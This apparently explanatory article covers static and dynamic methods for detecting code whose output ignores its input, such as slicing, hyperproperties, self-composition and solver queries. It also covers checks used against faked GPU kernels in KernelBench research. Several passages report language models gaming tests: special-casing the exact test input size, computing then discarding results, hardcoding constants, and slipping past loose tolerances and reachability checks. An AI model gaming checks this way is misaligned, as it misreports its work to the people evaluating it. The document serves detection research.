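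SPARK also has postconditions, which describe the result itself. The bank could add this one to its contract for `Fraud_Score`:

```ada
Post => (if Transactions'Length = 0 then Fraud_Score'Result = 0)
```

For an empty list, the honest version returns 0, but the lookup returns 87 unless one of its stored test lists is empty. GNATprove therefore could not prove the postcondition and would report that it might fail. The author could get around this by adding a branch for empty lists. To rule out every lookup, the bank would need a postcondition that defines the correct score for every list, which may take as much work as writing the function.

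## Inputs that enter the computation and cancel out

A `Depends` contract accepts `87 + 0 * Transactions'Length`, but a human reader would probably notice the multiplication by zero. The cancellation in this version is harder to spot:

```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    total = sum(t.amount for t in transactions)
    shares = [100 * t.amount / total for t in transactions]
    return round(sum(shares) - 13)
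```

The function converts each payment to its percentage share of the customer's total, adds up the shares and subtracts 13. For payments of 20, 30 and 150, the shares are 10, 15 and 75. They add up to 100, so the score is 87. The same happens for any list of positive amounts a₁, …, aₙ with total T:

100a₁/T + … + 100aₙ/T = 100(a₁ + … + aₙ)/T = 100T/T = 100

(The list must contain at least one transaction. For an empty list, the function returns −13.)

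A fraud model can reasonably calculate shares, because one payment much larger than the rest might mean that a thief has the card. Replacing `sum(shares)` with `max(shares)` would give a crude measure of this, and the customer above would score 62.

Computers usually store fractions with a small rounding error, so the shares may add up to 99.99999999999999. The call to `round` removes this error. If the function rounded each share separately, three equal payments would have shares of 33 each and the score would be 86, so the function would not be constant.

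### What the earlier methods find

None of the methods so far would report this function:

| Method | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Rules for constant returns | the function returns an expression, not a literal |
| Unused-parameter rules | the body mentions `transactions` twice |
| Liveness analysis | a later step reads every value |
| Constant propagation | `transactions` is "not constant", so the result is too |
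| Backward slicing | all three lines are in the slice |
| Taint tracking | data flows from `transactions` to the result |
| `Depends` contract | the result depends on the transactions, as required |

Algebraic simplification comes closest, since it can replace `x - x` with 0. Here, a tool would have to move the division by `total` outside the second sum and then detect that the remaining sum is the same as the first. A compiler that follows the floating-point standard can't move the division, because doing so could alter the last digits of the result.

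### Syntactic and semantic dependence

These methods all treat a value as dependent on whatever went into its calculation. This is syntactic dependence, which a tool can read from the code. Semantic dependence means that changing one value can change another. If a function ignores its input, its output may still depend on that input syntactically, but not semantically.

Mastroeni and Zanardini (2016), in *Abstract Program Slicing*, illustrate the difference with a five-line program:

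```
a := 1
b := b + 1
c := c + 2
e := e + 1
d := 2*c + b + a - a
```

Suppose we want to know which lines affect the final value of `d`. An ordinary slice leaves out only the line for `e`, because the last line uses `a`, `b` and `c`. A semantic slice also leaves out `a := 1`, because `a - a` is 0 whatever `a` is. If we only want to know whether `d` is odd or even, we can leave out the line for `c` as well, since `2*c` is always even. Mastroeni and Zanardini call this an abstract slice. It keeps the statements that affect a chosen property of a value, and may drop some that affect only the exact value.

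Semantic dependence can also be used to remove unnecessary arrows from a dependence graph, such as the one from `a := 1` to the last line. But removing arrows one at a time doesn't always help:

```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    k = 2 * len(transactions)
    return 87 + k % 2
```

The value of `k` depends on the length of the list, and `87 + k % 2` depends on `k`, since it is 87 when `k` is even and 88 when `k` is odd. Both arrows in the dependence graph are correct, but the function always returns 87 because `k` is never odd. A chain of arrows in the graph counts as a dependence between its two ends, even though the semantic dependences along it can cancel out.

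The shares version works the same way. The total depends on the amounts, each share depends on the total and an amount, and the last line would give a different score for a different set of shares. A tool can detect the cancellation only by analyzing all three lines together, and by then the graph already contains a path from the amounts to the score.

One remedy is to give the tool more facts about the values. Mastroeni and Zanardini's algorithms use a library of abstract properties, such as whether a number is odd or even. With that property, a tool can work out that `k` is always even. With no properties beyond exact values, their method reduces to standard slicing. To detect the cancellation in the shares version, the library would need a property like "these numbers add up to 100", which somebody would have to think of in advance. By Rice's theorem, no library can cover every cancellation.

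Abstract dependence can also reveal a problem in a function that isn't constant. The earlier function `80 + len(transactions) % 10` returns a score from 80 to 89 that depends on the length of the list. If the bank blocks every card with a score of at least 80, the decision to block doesn't depend on the list at all.

Programmers can also design a cancellation to defeat analysis. People who obfuscate code, to protect it from copying or to hide malware, use opaque predicates, which are conditions whose outcome the programmer knows in advance but a tool can't easily determine. For example, a condition might test whether the product of two consecutive integers is even, which it always is. If such a condition guards a branch that never runs, an analysis that can't determine the outcome has to include the branch. Arithmetic that cancels may be an accident, but there is little legitimate reason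 to put an opaque predicate in a scoring function.

### Reference programs that ignore their inputs

Some KernelBench problems also have inputs that cancel out. Each problem supplies a reference program and random inputs. A model writes a GPU kernel, a small program that runs many calculations in parallel on a graphics processor, and the kernel passes if its outputs match the reference's to within a tolerance.

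In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (February 2025), METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, tried to measure how much language models could speed up kernels. It first removed 45 of the benchmark's 250 tasks, filtering for outputs that hardly changed with the random seed, stayed between −0.01 and 0.01, or were too uniform. METR was concerned that if outputs hardly depended on the inputs, a model could cheat by storing the outputs.

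One type of task that the filters removed was `mean(softmax(x))`. Softmax turns a list of n numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1:

softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))

The n fractions add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. For 1,000 numbers, the mean is 0.001 whatever the numbers are. The cancellation is the same as in the shares version, with e^x in place of each amount.

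Another example was `relu(x-2)`, where `relu` replaces negative numbers with 0. If `x` is between 0 and 1, `x - 2` is negative and the result is 0. But if `x` is 3, the result is 1. The output is constant on the benchmark's inputs but not on all inputs, so the function does not meet the definition of input-independence. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the same two examples of functions that uniform random inputs can't test properly.

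METR also repaired some tasks instead of removing them. For example, a few neural networks kept state from one call to the next, which made that state an ambient input. METR changed these networks to take the state as a parameter.

KernelBench's developers also made repairs. *KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, reports that METR removed 43 tasks. It also describes sequences of operations that tended to cancel out. In some, one step enlarged the data and the next undid the enlargement. In others, a second normalisation had no effect. The developers had included these patterns to make the tasks more complex, but found that they were little help in judging a kernel's quality.

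They also fixed tasks that applied softmax after averaging the data down to a single number. The softmax of one number is e^x/e^x, which is always 1. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a kernel that a language model wrote for a task like this in the original benchmark. Its source code contains loops that compute the whole convolution (a weighted sum over neighbouring values) and store the average of the results in `mean_val`. The code never uses `mean_val` after that, and writes tanh(1) times a scaling factor to every position. The reported speedup was 123.6 times, perhaps because the compiler deleted the unused loops.

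The kernel gives the same answer as the reference for ordinary finite inputs, apart from rounding, although Lange and colleagues present it as an example of cheating. It has the structure of a typical fake, and a backward slice from its output would drop the convolution.

### Three ways to get zero

The three KernelBench problems that Zhang and colleagues proved constant are all from Level 2, where each problem is a chain of several operations. Each proof requires an analysis to use a different fact.

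Problem 83 is the simplest. It applies a convolution and a normalisation, caps every number at zero, and then clamps the result to the range from 0 to 1. A final dropout step, which discards some numbers at random, leaves the zeros unchanged. A tool that tracks ranges could prove that the output is zero without any information about the convolution, because the range is "at most 0" after the cap and "exactly 0" after the clamp.

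For Problem 80, the tool has to track the shape of the data. The reference multiplies the input by a matrix and takes the largest number in each row, leaving one column. It then subtracts each row's mean, which equals the row's only number, so the result is 0. The last operation, an activation function called GELU, leaves 0 unchanged. If the rows still had two or more numbers when the mean was subtracted, the result would usually not be zero.

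Problem 23 requires algebra over a whole group of values. It applies a convolution, then group normalisation (GroupNorm), and then takes the mean of the results for each item in the batch. GroupNorm replaces each value v with

γ(v − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of v's group, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are adjustable weights for each channel. The differences v − μ always add up to zero within a group. For example, the values 2, 4 and 9 have a mean of 5, and their differences from it are −3, −1 and 4. If γ is 1 and β is 0 throughout, the normalised values also add up to zero, and so their mean is zero.

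PyTorch, the library that KernelBench's references use, sets γ to 1 and β to 0 in a new GroupNorm layer. Zhang and colleagues describe the output as zero regardless of the weights, but this isn't quite right for Problem 23. Suppose a group has two channels with one value each, 2 and 6, and training has changed their γ to 1 and 3. The differences from the mean are −2 and 2. Multiplying them by γ gives −2 and 6, which no longer cancel. Swapping the two input values gives 2 and −6, so the result depends on the input.

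If γ and β belong to r, Problem 23's reference depends on its inputs. A kernel that returns zeros is correct for the benchmark's untrained layer but could be wrong in a trained network.

Measuring outputs can miss cases that these derivations catch. Lange and colleagues adapted METR's filters and looked for tasks whose outputs varied by less than 0.01 across random inputs. They flagged Problems 23 and 80 but not Problem 83, even though its operations can only give zero.

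### When a constant is the right answer

On these problems, a kernel that performs the full computation can still produce incorrect results. A kernel that filled the output with zeros would have been correct on the first attempt at Problem 23. *KernelBench* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports ten attempts at this problem by the language model DeepSeek-R1. Three failed to compile, three others compiled but gave incorrect results, and the eighth was correct and slightly faster than before.

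Researchers disagree about how to count such kernels. *daVinci-kernel* (2026), a system that trains a model to choose and apply optimisation techniques, reports one as a success. For a chain of operations matching Problem 83, its kernel checks whether the lower limit is 0 and, if so, writes zeros without running the convolution or the normalisation, which makes it twice as fast as the reference. Without the learned technique, the model wrote its own normalisation code, which often gave wrong results and averaged 0.79 times the reference's speed.

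*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) excludes Problems 23, 80 and 83 because a kernel can pass them without performing the intended computation. For the rest, it allows algebraic simplifications that hold for every valid input and weight, but not shortcuts that hold only for the test inputs. By that standard alone, returning zeros would be legitimate for Problems 80 and 83, but not for Problem 23 if trained weights count as valid.

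Cancellation can also be partial. In Problem 14, the reference multiplies an input x by a matrix, adds up the results, divides by 2 and multiplies by a scaling factor s. Tam and colleagues show that a kernel can add up the matrix's rows first:

Σⱼ (xWᵀ)ⱼ / 2 · s = x(Σⱼ Wⱼ) / 2 · s

The right-hand side replaces a full matrix multiplication with multiplication by a single vector, which requires much less computation. The answer still depends on x, but most of the original work was unnecessary. Tam and colleagues excluded eight problems of this kind because success depends mainly on finding the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues kept three of those eight because the outputs of those three still depend on the data.

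A constant result, like a missing data path, is evidence of a fake only if the specification requires the result to vary. If a benchmark has a reference program, a reviewer can check whether that program's output is constant before accusing a model of returning a constant. The bank's `fraud_score` has no reference program, but the bank's request implies that scores should vary, so the shares version can't be a faster way to calculate the same score.

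### Constant to within the tolerance

In some specifications, the correct output varies with the input, but by less than a test can detect. Suppose a test accepts any answer within ε of the correct one. If all the correct answers lie in a range no wider than 2ε, a function can pass every test by returning the middle of that range. For example, if the bank accepts errors of up to 5 points and its test customers should score between 82 and 92, `return 87` passes.

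Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, found this problem in a KernelBench task that applies softmax to 393,216 numbers. The outputs add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025. The official check accepts errors of 0.01, about 4,000 times the average output. A kernel that returns all zeros therefore passes every official trial, although the correct output depends on the input.

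The check allows an error of 0.01 plus 1% of the correct value, so it accepts a zero whenever the correct value is below about 0.0101. For n inputs between 0 and 1, no softmax output can exceed e/(e + n − 1). This maximum falls below 0.0101 once n reaches about 270, so an all-zeros kernel would pass for any longer list. With 64 inputs, zeros would fail, but Du and colleagues calculate that the check would still miss a relative error of 39%.

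They also put deliberate faults into working kernels to see which the check missed. The tolerance hid 28 faults in softmax but only 9 in log-softmax, which has the same structure but returns the logarithms of the fractions. Those logarithms are around 10 in size, so an allowed error of 0.01 is small in comparison.

Averages of random data cause a similar problem. The mean of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1/√(12n). For a million numbers, that is about 0.0003, so a kernel that always returned 0.5 would almost certainly pass a test with a tolerance of 0.01. METR noticed that loss functions and averages depend less on the random seed as the input grows, and repaired some of these tasks by also varying the spread of the inputs.

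The same effect can hide a wrong calculation. One KernelBench task calculates the average hinge loss, a measure of classification error, over a table of 32,768 by 32,768 predictions. Zhang and colleagues found that a kernel written by the language model Kimi K2.6 matched the targets to the table's rows instead of its columns. With over a billion random entries, the wrong average was so close to the correct one that the kernel passed at a tolerance of 0.001, with a reported speedup of 8.3 times.

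The tolerance can only be tightened so far, because correct kernels may add numbers in a different order from the reference and so round differently. Zhang and colleagues estimate that these differences can reach 0.0006, so they chose a tolerance of 0.001. That is still about 400 times the average output of the large softmax, so the all-zeros kernel would pass this test too. A tolerance relative to each correct value would catch it, because zero differs from any positive correct value by 100%, but it could reject correct kernels when the true answer is close to zero.

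Static analysis does not depend on the tolerance. If a kernel returns only zeros, a dataflow tool finds no path from the input to the output. This is enough to show that the kernel is wrong, because softmax must depend on its input. But a kernel that multiplied each input by one millionth would still pass the official test, even though it would have a path from input to output and its output would change with its input.

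## Comparing the outputs of two different inputs

No dependence analysis flags the shares version of `fraud_score`, because its calculation uses the payments. Yet customers with different payments all score 87. A two-run comparison checks whether two executions that differ in one input can produce different outputs. A solver can sometimes check every pair of inputs at once, while a tester who only runs the function can check a sample with little computation.

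### A property of pairs of runs

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe an execution as a trace, which is a sequence of program states. A trace property is a set of allowed traces, and a program satisfies it if all the program's traces are in the set. "The program never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because a checker can evaluate each run on its own. "The score is between 0 and 100" is also a trace property, and `return 87` satisfies it.

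Input-independence is not a trace property. Suppose the honest version returns 50 for one customer and 87 for another. `return 50` would give the same output for the first customer, and `return 87` would give the same output for the second. Both functions ignore their input, so a trace property that accepted every input-independent function would have to allow both runs. The same is true of every other run of the honest version, so the property would accept the honest version too.

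Clarkson and Schneider call a property of a program's whole set of traces a hyperproperty. Noninterference is one, and so is a limit on the average response time over all runs. Input-independence is one of the easier hyperproperties to check because two runs are always enough to disprove it. This makes it what they call a k-safety hyperproperty, with k equal to 2. They show that ordinary proofs by invariant (a condition that stays true throughout a run) work for k-safety.

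### One program that runs the function twice

Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, reduce the problem to a check on a single program. Self-composition joins a program to a copy of itself with renamed variables, so that one run of the combined program contains two runs of the original:

```python
def compare(list1, list2):
    score1 = fraud_score(list1)
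    score2 = fraud_score(list2)
    assert score1 == score2
```

`fraud_score` ignores its input if and only if no pair of lists can make the assertion fail. The reduction is exact for functions that always finish, so it adds no false connections of the kind a dependence graph contains. Any imprecision comes from the tool that checks the assertion.

Both runs must start with the same ambient inputs. If `fraud_score` writes to a database, the second call in the sketch would start with different database contents than the first. Full self-composition avoids this by giving each copy its own database variable, with the same initial contents.

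A reviewer can simplify the check by fixing one of the two lists, because a function ignores its input if every list gives the same result as one chosen list. If the function also has no ambient inputs, the reviewer can run it once, get 87, and check whether any list gives a different result. "The result is 87" is an ordinary trace property, but the reviewer needs a candidate value to state it.

### A solver query for the shares version

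An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes a set of formulas and looks for values that make them all true. Suppose the first customer has payments *a* and *b*, and the second has *c* and *d*. The query for the shares version is whether there are positive numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for which

100a/(a + b) + 100b/(a + b) − 13 ≠ 100c/(c + d) + 100d/(c + d) − 13

With the Python interface to Z3, a widely used solver, the query looks like this:

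```python
from z3 import Reals, Solver

a, b, c, d = Reals("a b c d")

def score(x, y):
    total = x + y
    return 100 * x / total + 100 * y / total - 13

s = Solver()
s.add(a > 0, b > 0, c > 0, d > 0)
s.add(score(a, b) != score(c, d))
print(s.check())
```

The answer should be `unsat` (unsatisfiable). The shares of positive payments always add up to 100, so both sides equal 87. The query then requires 87 ≠ 87, which no values can make true.

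The query leaves out `round`, which is safe because two equal numbers are still equal after rounding. So an `unsat` answer proves that the function is constant on lists of two positive payments.

The solver's proof doesn't cover lists of three payments or comparisons between lists of two and three, but the general algebra does. If the reviewer fixes one input, they need one query for each length to check whether any list of that length gives a score other than 87. A query that includes the empty list finds a difference, because the function returns −13 for that list.

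The condition that the payments are positive also matters. If a customer pays 1 and gets a refund of 1, the total is 0, and Python raises an exception when dividing by it. Z3 allows a division by zero to have any value, so without the condition it could report a difference that no real run would produce.

When the scores can differ, the solver returns two inputs with different scores. If the function used `max(shares)`, the solver might return payments of 1 and 1, which score 37, and payments of 3 and 1, which score 62. The reviewer can run the function on both lists to confirm that it depends on its input, without trusting the solver.

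### Keeping the two runs in step

Branches multiply the number of cases to compare. *Sound Symbolic Execution via Abstract Interpretation and its Application to Security* (2023) points out that one branch on a value that differs between the runs leads to four pairs of paths. In the earlier version that sets `base` and `penalty` to 90 and 3 for long lists and to 97 and 10 for short ones, the two lists can be long and long, long and short, short and long, or short and short. Both scores are 87 in all four cases, so the comparison proves the function constant, which constant propagation couldn't do.

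Loops are harder. In this version, `2 * n % 2` is always 0, so the input cancels on every pass, but the number of passes comes from a settings file:

```python
def fraud_score(transactions):
    n = len(transactions)
    score = 0
    for i in range(settings.read("rounds")):
        score = (31 * score + 7 + 2 * n % 2) % 101
    return score
```

Plain self-composition finishes the first loop before it starts the second. To compare the results, a verifier needs an exact description of the score after any number of rounds. A product program also contains both runs but can interleave them:

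```python
score1 = score2 = 0
for i in range(rounds):
    score1 = (31 * score1 + 7 + 2 * n1 % 2) % 101
    score2 = (31 * score2 + 7 + 2 * n2 % 2) % 101
assert score1 == score2
```

The invariant `score1 == score2` is now enough. It is true at the start because both scores are 0. If it is true before a pass, both lines do the same arithmetic on the same number, so it is still true afterwards. The verifier doesn't need to determine the score itself. The method becomes more awkward if each run loops over its own list, because one list may end before the other.

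Relational symbolic execution pairs the two runs in the engine instead of in the program. In Farina, Chong and Gaboardi's *Relational Symbolic Execution* (2017), a variable holds one symbol if it has the same value in both runs and a pair of symbols if it may differ. For `fraud_score`, the settings would be single symbols and the transactions would be a pair. The engine can then do any calculation on shared values once instead of twice and drop pairs of paths that contradict what is known about the two inputs.

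Farina and colleagues compared their prototype, RelSym, with basic versions of self-composition and product programs. On the largest example, RelSym needed 139 seconds and 10,921 calls to the solver, while they had to stop self-composition because it was taking too long. Most of the other examples took less than half a second with RelSym. In one of these, RelSym and self-composition both took 0.22 seconds and a product program took 1.49. In another, self-composition was about ten times faster than RelSym. Farina and colleagues conclude that no method is always best. Their examples are small programs in a research language with arrays and simple loops, so the times are of little use for predicting how the methods would perform on a bank's scoring system.

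### Checking Python and C

Nagini, a verifier for Python with type annotations, can check this kind of property. Eilers, Meier and Müller (2021), in *Product Programs in the Wild*, extended it to check information flow using product programs. Here is a sketch of a check on the earlier fake that doubles the length of the list and then takes the remainder after division by 2:

```python
from nagini_contracts.contracts import *

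def fraud_score(n: int) -> int:
    Ensures(Low(Result()))
    k = 2 * n
    return 87 + k % 2
```

`Low(Result())` requires the result to be the same in both runs. The length `n` has no such annotation, so it may differ. If Nagini verifies the function, the result is constant for every integer `n`, however large. The programmer has to write the annotations, including an invariant for each loop.

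CBMC, a model checker for C, requires less preparation but proves less. It unrolls loops a fixed number of times and gives the result to a solver. For the C version of `fraud_score` that counts large payments and multiplies the count by zero, this is enough:

```c
int fraud_score(const int *amounts, int n);

int main(void) {
    int first[2], second[2];
    __CPROVER_assert(fraud_score(first, 2) == fraud_score(second, 2),
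                     "same score");
}
```

The program never fills the two arrays, so CBMC checks the assertion for every value they could hold. With 32-bit integers, there are 2^128 combinations. If the assertion holds for all of them, the function is constant on lists of two payments, but lists of three require a separate check.

A tool that compares two versions of a program can also show that a function always returns the same value. *P3* (Sharma, Schemmel and Cadar, 2025) uses product programs to check patches, for example to verify that a patch only reorganises the code. To test whether `fraud_score` always returns 87, a reviewer could write a patch that replaces its body with `return 87`, then check whether the patched version always behaves like the original.

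VeriPy makes a similar comparison for annotated Python. Lwin (2026), in *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components*, lists nine components of 7 to 98 lines that the tool verified, each against its own specification. With one of its two proof systems, each took between 3 and 23 seconds, but a component of 94 lines needed 357 lines of supporting definitions and proofs. In ten separate comparisons between an old and a new version, the tool proved four pairs equivalent, and in two of those four the code hadn't changed.

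Several features of ordinary code can stop a solver from reaching an answer:

- **Loops.** RelSym needs an invariant from the user when the number of passes is unknown. If the invariant is too weak, the solver may return a pair of inputs that doesn't really give different outputs.
- **Fractions.** The query for the shares version used exact real numbers instead of the rounded fractions that computers store. Tools can model the rounding exactly, but the formulas are much harder to solve.
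- **Text.** VeriPy supports regular expressions (search patterns for text) only from a fixed list that its developer studied. Fingerprints are worse. If the lookup stores scores under cryptographic fingerprints, a solver would have to find a list that produces a stored fingerprint, and such fingerprints are meant to make that infeasible.
- **External calls.** VeriPy needs an explicit model of each library function. A tool that treats `riskmodel.predict` as unknown can assume different results for different lists, and will report a difference even if the library always returns 87.

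If the solver runs out of time, the reviewer has no evidence either way. For the lookup with fingerprints, the reviewer doesn't need the solver, because the bank's test files contain lists that match. Running the function on two of them proves that it depends on its input.

### Varying the input and watching the output

A tester can also generate many inputs, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the output changes. This works on almost any function that runs, including one that uses text, fractions and library calls. The shares version returns 87 for every non-empty list of positive payments, so the tester would suspect almost immediately that its output ignores its input.

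The result for the lookup is more surprising. Suppose there are a million possible lists and the function stores answers for three of them. A random list matches one of the three with a probability of 0.000003. The probability that at least one of 1,000 random lists does is

1 − (1 − 0.000003)^1000 ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3%

In the other 99.7% of cases, all 1,000 scores are 87 and the tester flags the function as constant. The tester would need about 231,000 random lists for an even chance of a match, and about a million for a 95% chance. Real customers can have far more than a million different lists of transactions, so in practice a random match would almost never happen.

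Implicit-flow analysis correctly showed that this function's output depends on its input. The random test wrongly suggests that it doesn't, but does reveal that the function is a fake. The tester can get both answers right by also running the bank's published test cases. If a function should return any number from 0 to 100, scores that vary on the published tests but never on fresh inputs are a strong sign of special-casing. The same pattern would be weaker evidence of special-casing in a function that detects rare events, such as `is_stolen`.

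The length-based version, `80 + len(transactions) % 10`, passes if the lists have different lengths. It fails if the tester keeps the length fixed and changes only the amounts and countries:

| Version | Lists of varied length | Fixed length, varied payments |
|---|---|---|
| `return 87` | constant | constant |
| shares | constant | constant |
| lookup | almost certainly constant | almost certainly constant |
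| length-based | varies | constant |
| checksum | varies | varies |
| honest | varies | varies |

The last row assumes that the random payments include some suspicious ones. If every payment were small and made at home, the real version would return 0 each time and appear to ignore its input. The inputs have to vary in ways that should affect the output.

Running a function provides information that a dependence graph doesn't record. It measures how often an input's influence matters and how large that influence is, and it can show cancellation by a later step as an unchanged result. But if 1,000 random lists all give 87, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of the lists from that generator would give another score. In a population of a million, that could still be almost 3,000 lists.

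### The kernel that returned its input

If a reference program is available, varying the input can also reveal wrong answers from functions that do depend on their inputs. Zhang and colleagues did this for KernelBench, whose standard tests mostly use random numbers between 0 and 1. Their hidden tests use the original numbers and the same numbers multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. A kernel has to match the reference on all four distributions.

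One problem is to write a fast version of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The standard inputs contain no negative numbers, so the correct output is the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, the exact size in the test, and if so returned it unchanged. Its reported speedup was 374 times. When Zhang and colleagues negated the inputs, every correct output was 0, but the kernel returned the negative numbers.

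For any other input size, the kernel ran a genuine ReLU, so a tester who varied the size would have found nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues changed the values and kept the sizes fixed, partly because writing a kernel for one particular size is a legitimate way to make it faster. A dependence graph would not have revealed the problem, because it would have an arrow from each input number to the corresponding output number, as it would for a genuine ReLU kernel.

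For 35 of the 250 problems (14%), at least one kernel from the seven models passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. The hidden tests alone affected 29 of these problems (11.6% of the 250), while a separate correction to how the benchmark measures speedup also affected the other six (2.4%). Negated inputs caught the most failures. Not all failures came from shortcuts. One kernel used a variance formula that loses precision on larger numbers, and its error reached 0.236 when the inputs were tripled.

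Some shortcuts still passed the hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review 453 kernels that had passed and were faster than the reference. Both models flagged six, and the researchers judged four of those to be hacks after reading the code. In one case, the reference computes the overall length of a set of 32 vectors and divides by it. Each vector normally has length 1 by then, so the overall length is √32, and Gemini Flash's kernel used that constant instead of computing it. This gives a wrong answer if one of the vectors is zero, which never happened in the hidden tests.

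A model could also learn to anticipate four fixed distributions. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a language model read each kernel, identify its assumptions, and generate inputs that break them. For the kernel above, such an input would make one of the vectors zero.

### Which way the score should move

The bank has no reference program for `fraud_score`, but it can still say how some changes should affect the result. For example, adding a suspicious payment to a customer's list should never lower the score. Metamorphic testing checks expectations like this by comparing two runs. It checks the direction of any difference between the results, rather than whether there is one.

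The honest version satisfies this rule, since one more suspicious payment can't reduce the percentage that are suspicious. The checksum version, which passed both columns of the table, returns an effectively random new score after any change, so the score falls about half the time. Ten such tests would have about a 0.1% chance of missing it. The length-based version breaks the rule only when the last digit of the length goes from 9 to 0. The lookup breaks it if the tester starts from the stored list `STOLEN_CARD`, because one more suspicious payment changes the score from 91 to 87.

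A relational tool such as RelSym can sometimes prove a rule like this instead of testing it on sampled inputs. Farina and colleagues verify a program that takes a list of cumulative probabilities and finds the first position that satisfies a threshold. For lists of five numbers, they prove that raising the probabilities never moves the answer to a later position. RelSym can use the assumption that each probability in the second list is at least as high as the corresponding one in the first to reduce the number of path pairs in each pass of the loop from 13 to 8.

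`return 87` also satisfies the bank's rule, because a constant score never falls. The bank would also need a case where the score must rise, such as adding a payment of 9,000 to a list of only small payments made at home.

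## Static checkers tried on AI-written code

People who train or rank code-writing models have to judge thousands of programs without reading them, and some have added static checks to their tests. Most of the published checks are for GPU kernels. A model does well on these tasks if its kernel is correct and faster than PyTorch. Since PyTorch can already produce the correct answer, the easiest way to cheat is to call PyTorch and present its answer as the kernel's.

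### Can the program reach the kernel?

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for graphics processors. Each attempt earned a reward of 0 if the kernel failed to compile or gave a wrong answer. A correct kernel earned more the faster it ran.

They identified six kinds of fake. Most of these return the right answer, and their output depends on their input, but the kernel makes no real contribution to it. The dataflow question is still whether the output depends on a given source, but the source is now the kernel instead of the input. PRBench similarly required the plotted curves to depend on the simulation.

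Their static check has three steps:

1. Parse the code into a syntax tree and list the kernels it defines.
2. Start at the class that the test calls and collect every name it mentions. If a name belongs to another function or class in the file, collect the names in there too, and continue until nothing new turns up.
3. Require at least one kernel to be among the collected names. Otherwise, the reward is 0.

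Suppose the bank wants `fraud_score` to use a new function, `amount_risk`, and receives this:

```python
def amount_risk(transactions):
    large = sum(t.amount > 5000 for t in transactions)
    return round(100 * large / len(transactions))

def fraud_score(transactions):
    risk = amount_risk(transactions)
    return 87
```

A reachability check that starts at `fraud_score` finds the name `amount_risk` and passes the code. A backward slice from `return 87` leaves out the call, because the score doesn't depend on `risk`.

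The next table applies both methods to the six kinds of fake. It is an analysis of the code examples that Tehrani and colleagues give, not a result they measured.

| Fake | What the code does | Reachability | Slice from the return value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | calls the PyTorch operation directly | catches | catches |
| Forgotten kernel | defines a kernel but never calls it | catches | catches |
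| Unused output | runs a kernel and discards its result | misses | catches |
| Ghost optimisation | calls the kernel only in a branch that never runs | misses | misses |
| Identity | has a kernel copy PyTorch's answer | misses | misses |
| No-op | has a kernel add 0 or multiply by 1 | misses | misses |

Reachability analysis catches two of the six examples, and slicing catches one more. In the unused-output example, PyTorch computes an output and an internal state, a kernel processes the output, and the function returns part of the state. The kernel's name is reachable, but the slice does not include the kernel's result.

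The ghost example calls the kernel only if a field called `_ext` is non-empty, but the field is always empty. An ordinary slice has to include both branches. Sparse conditional constant propagation could remove the dead branch, but only if the tool could show that nothing ever fills the field.

In the identity and no-op fakes, the answer passes through a kernel, so a dependence analysis correctly finds a path. To detect these fakes, a tool would need to determine what the kernel computes. Algebraic simplification could remove an addition of zero if the tool could analyze the kernel and determine that the added values were all zeros.

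The check catches even these two cases only under certain conditions. A program passes if it has one reachable kernel, so an author can forget to call an important kernel if the program calls a trivial one. The check also counts names rather than calls, so mentioning a kernel is enough to pass, as with unused-parameter rules.

None of the six kinds is a kernel that returns a constant. Lange and colleagues reproduced a program that calculates a convolution and then ignores the result. It would pass the reachability check because it launches its kernel, and it would also pass a slice that stopped at the kernel's name. The slice would have to continue inside the kernel and back to the input to catch it. Tehrani and colleagues removed problems that a model could solve by filling the output with a constant, which reduced the opportunity for such fakes.

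A second GPT-5 judges the programs that pass the reachability check. Its prompt lists the known kinds of fake and lets it report new ones. After training, the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt rose from 43.7% to 77.0%. That increase reflects the whole training system, so it doesn't show how many fakes the static check caught.

### Patterns in text and patterns in trees

KernelBench's developers added a simpler checker in January 2026. *Static Kernel Code Checker* (simonguozirui, 2025) describes a tool that searches the code for patterns that are prohibited or merely suspicious. These include code that wraps PyTorch operations, and code that tries a kernel but falls back on PyTorch if the kernel fails. According to the description, the list is incomplete and the checker does not replace runtime checks. The kernel that returned its input unchanged on the ReLU problem shows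 why runtime checks are still needed, since it gave wrong answers for negative numbers without needing any forbidden function.

The checker uses regular expressions, and its developers plan to add checks based on syntax trees. Regular expressions are unreliable even for the simplest fake, a function that returns a fixed number. The expression `^\s*return \d+\s*$` matches any line that consists only of `return` and a whole number. It finds `return 87`, but also `return 0` in the genuine `fraud_score`, where 0 is the correct result for an empty list. It misses `return (87)` and `return 87  # default`.

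Python's parser discards the comment and the extra brackets, so all three versions of the fake have the same syntax tree. The tree also shows that `return 0` is inside an `if` and that other statements follow it. For kernels, a text search for `torch.softmax` would match a comment that mentions the function and miss `from torch import softmax as s`. A tree-based checker can trace `s` back to the import. Neither method can easily trace a function name that the program builds at runtime.

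Several other projects already use syntax trees:

- *KernelGenBench* (2026) blocks calls to certain PyTorch internals and the use of `ctypes`, which lets Python call compiled libraries. Its checks together intercepted 13 shortcuts when models had one attempt per task and 30 when they had five. These counts don't include any shortcuts that got through.
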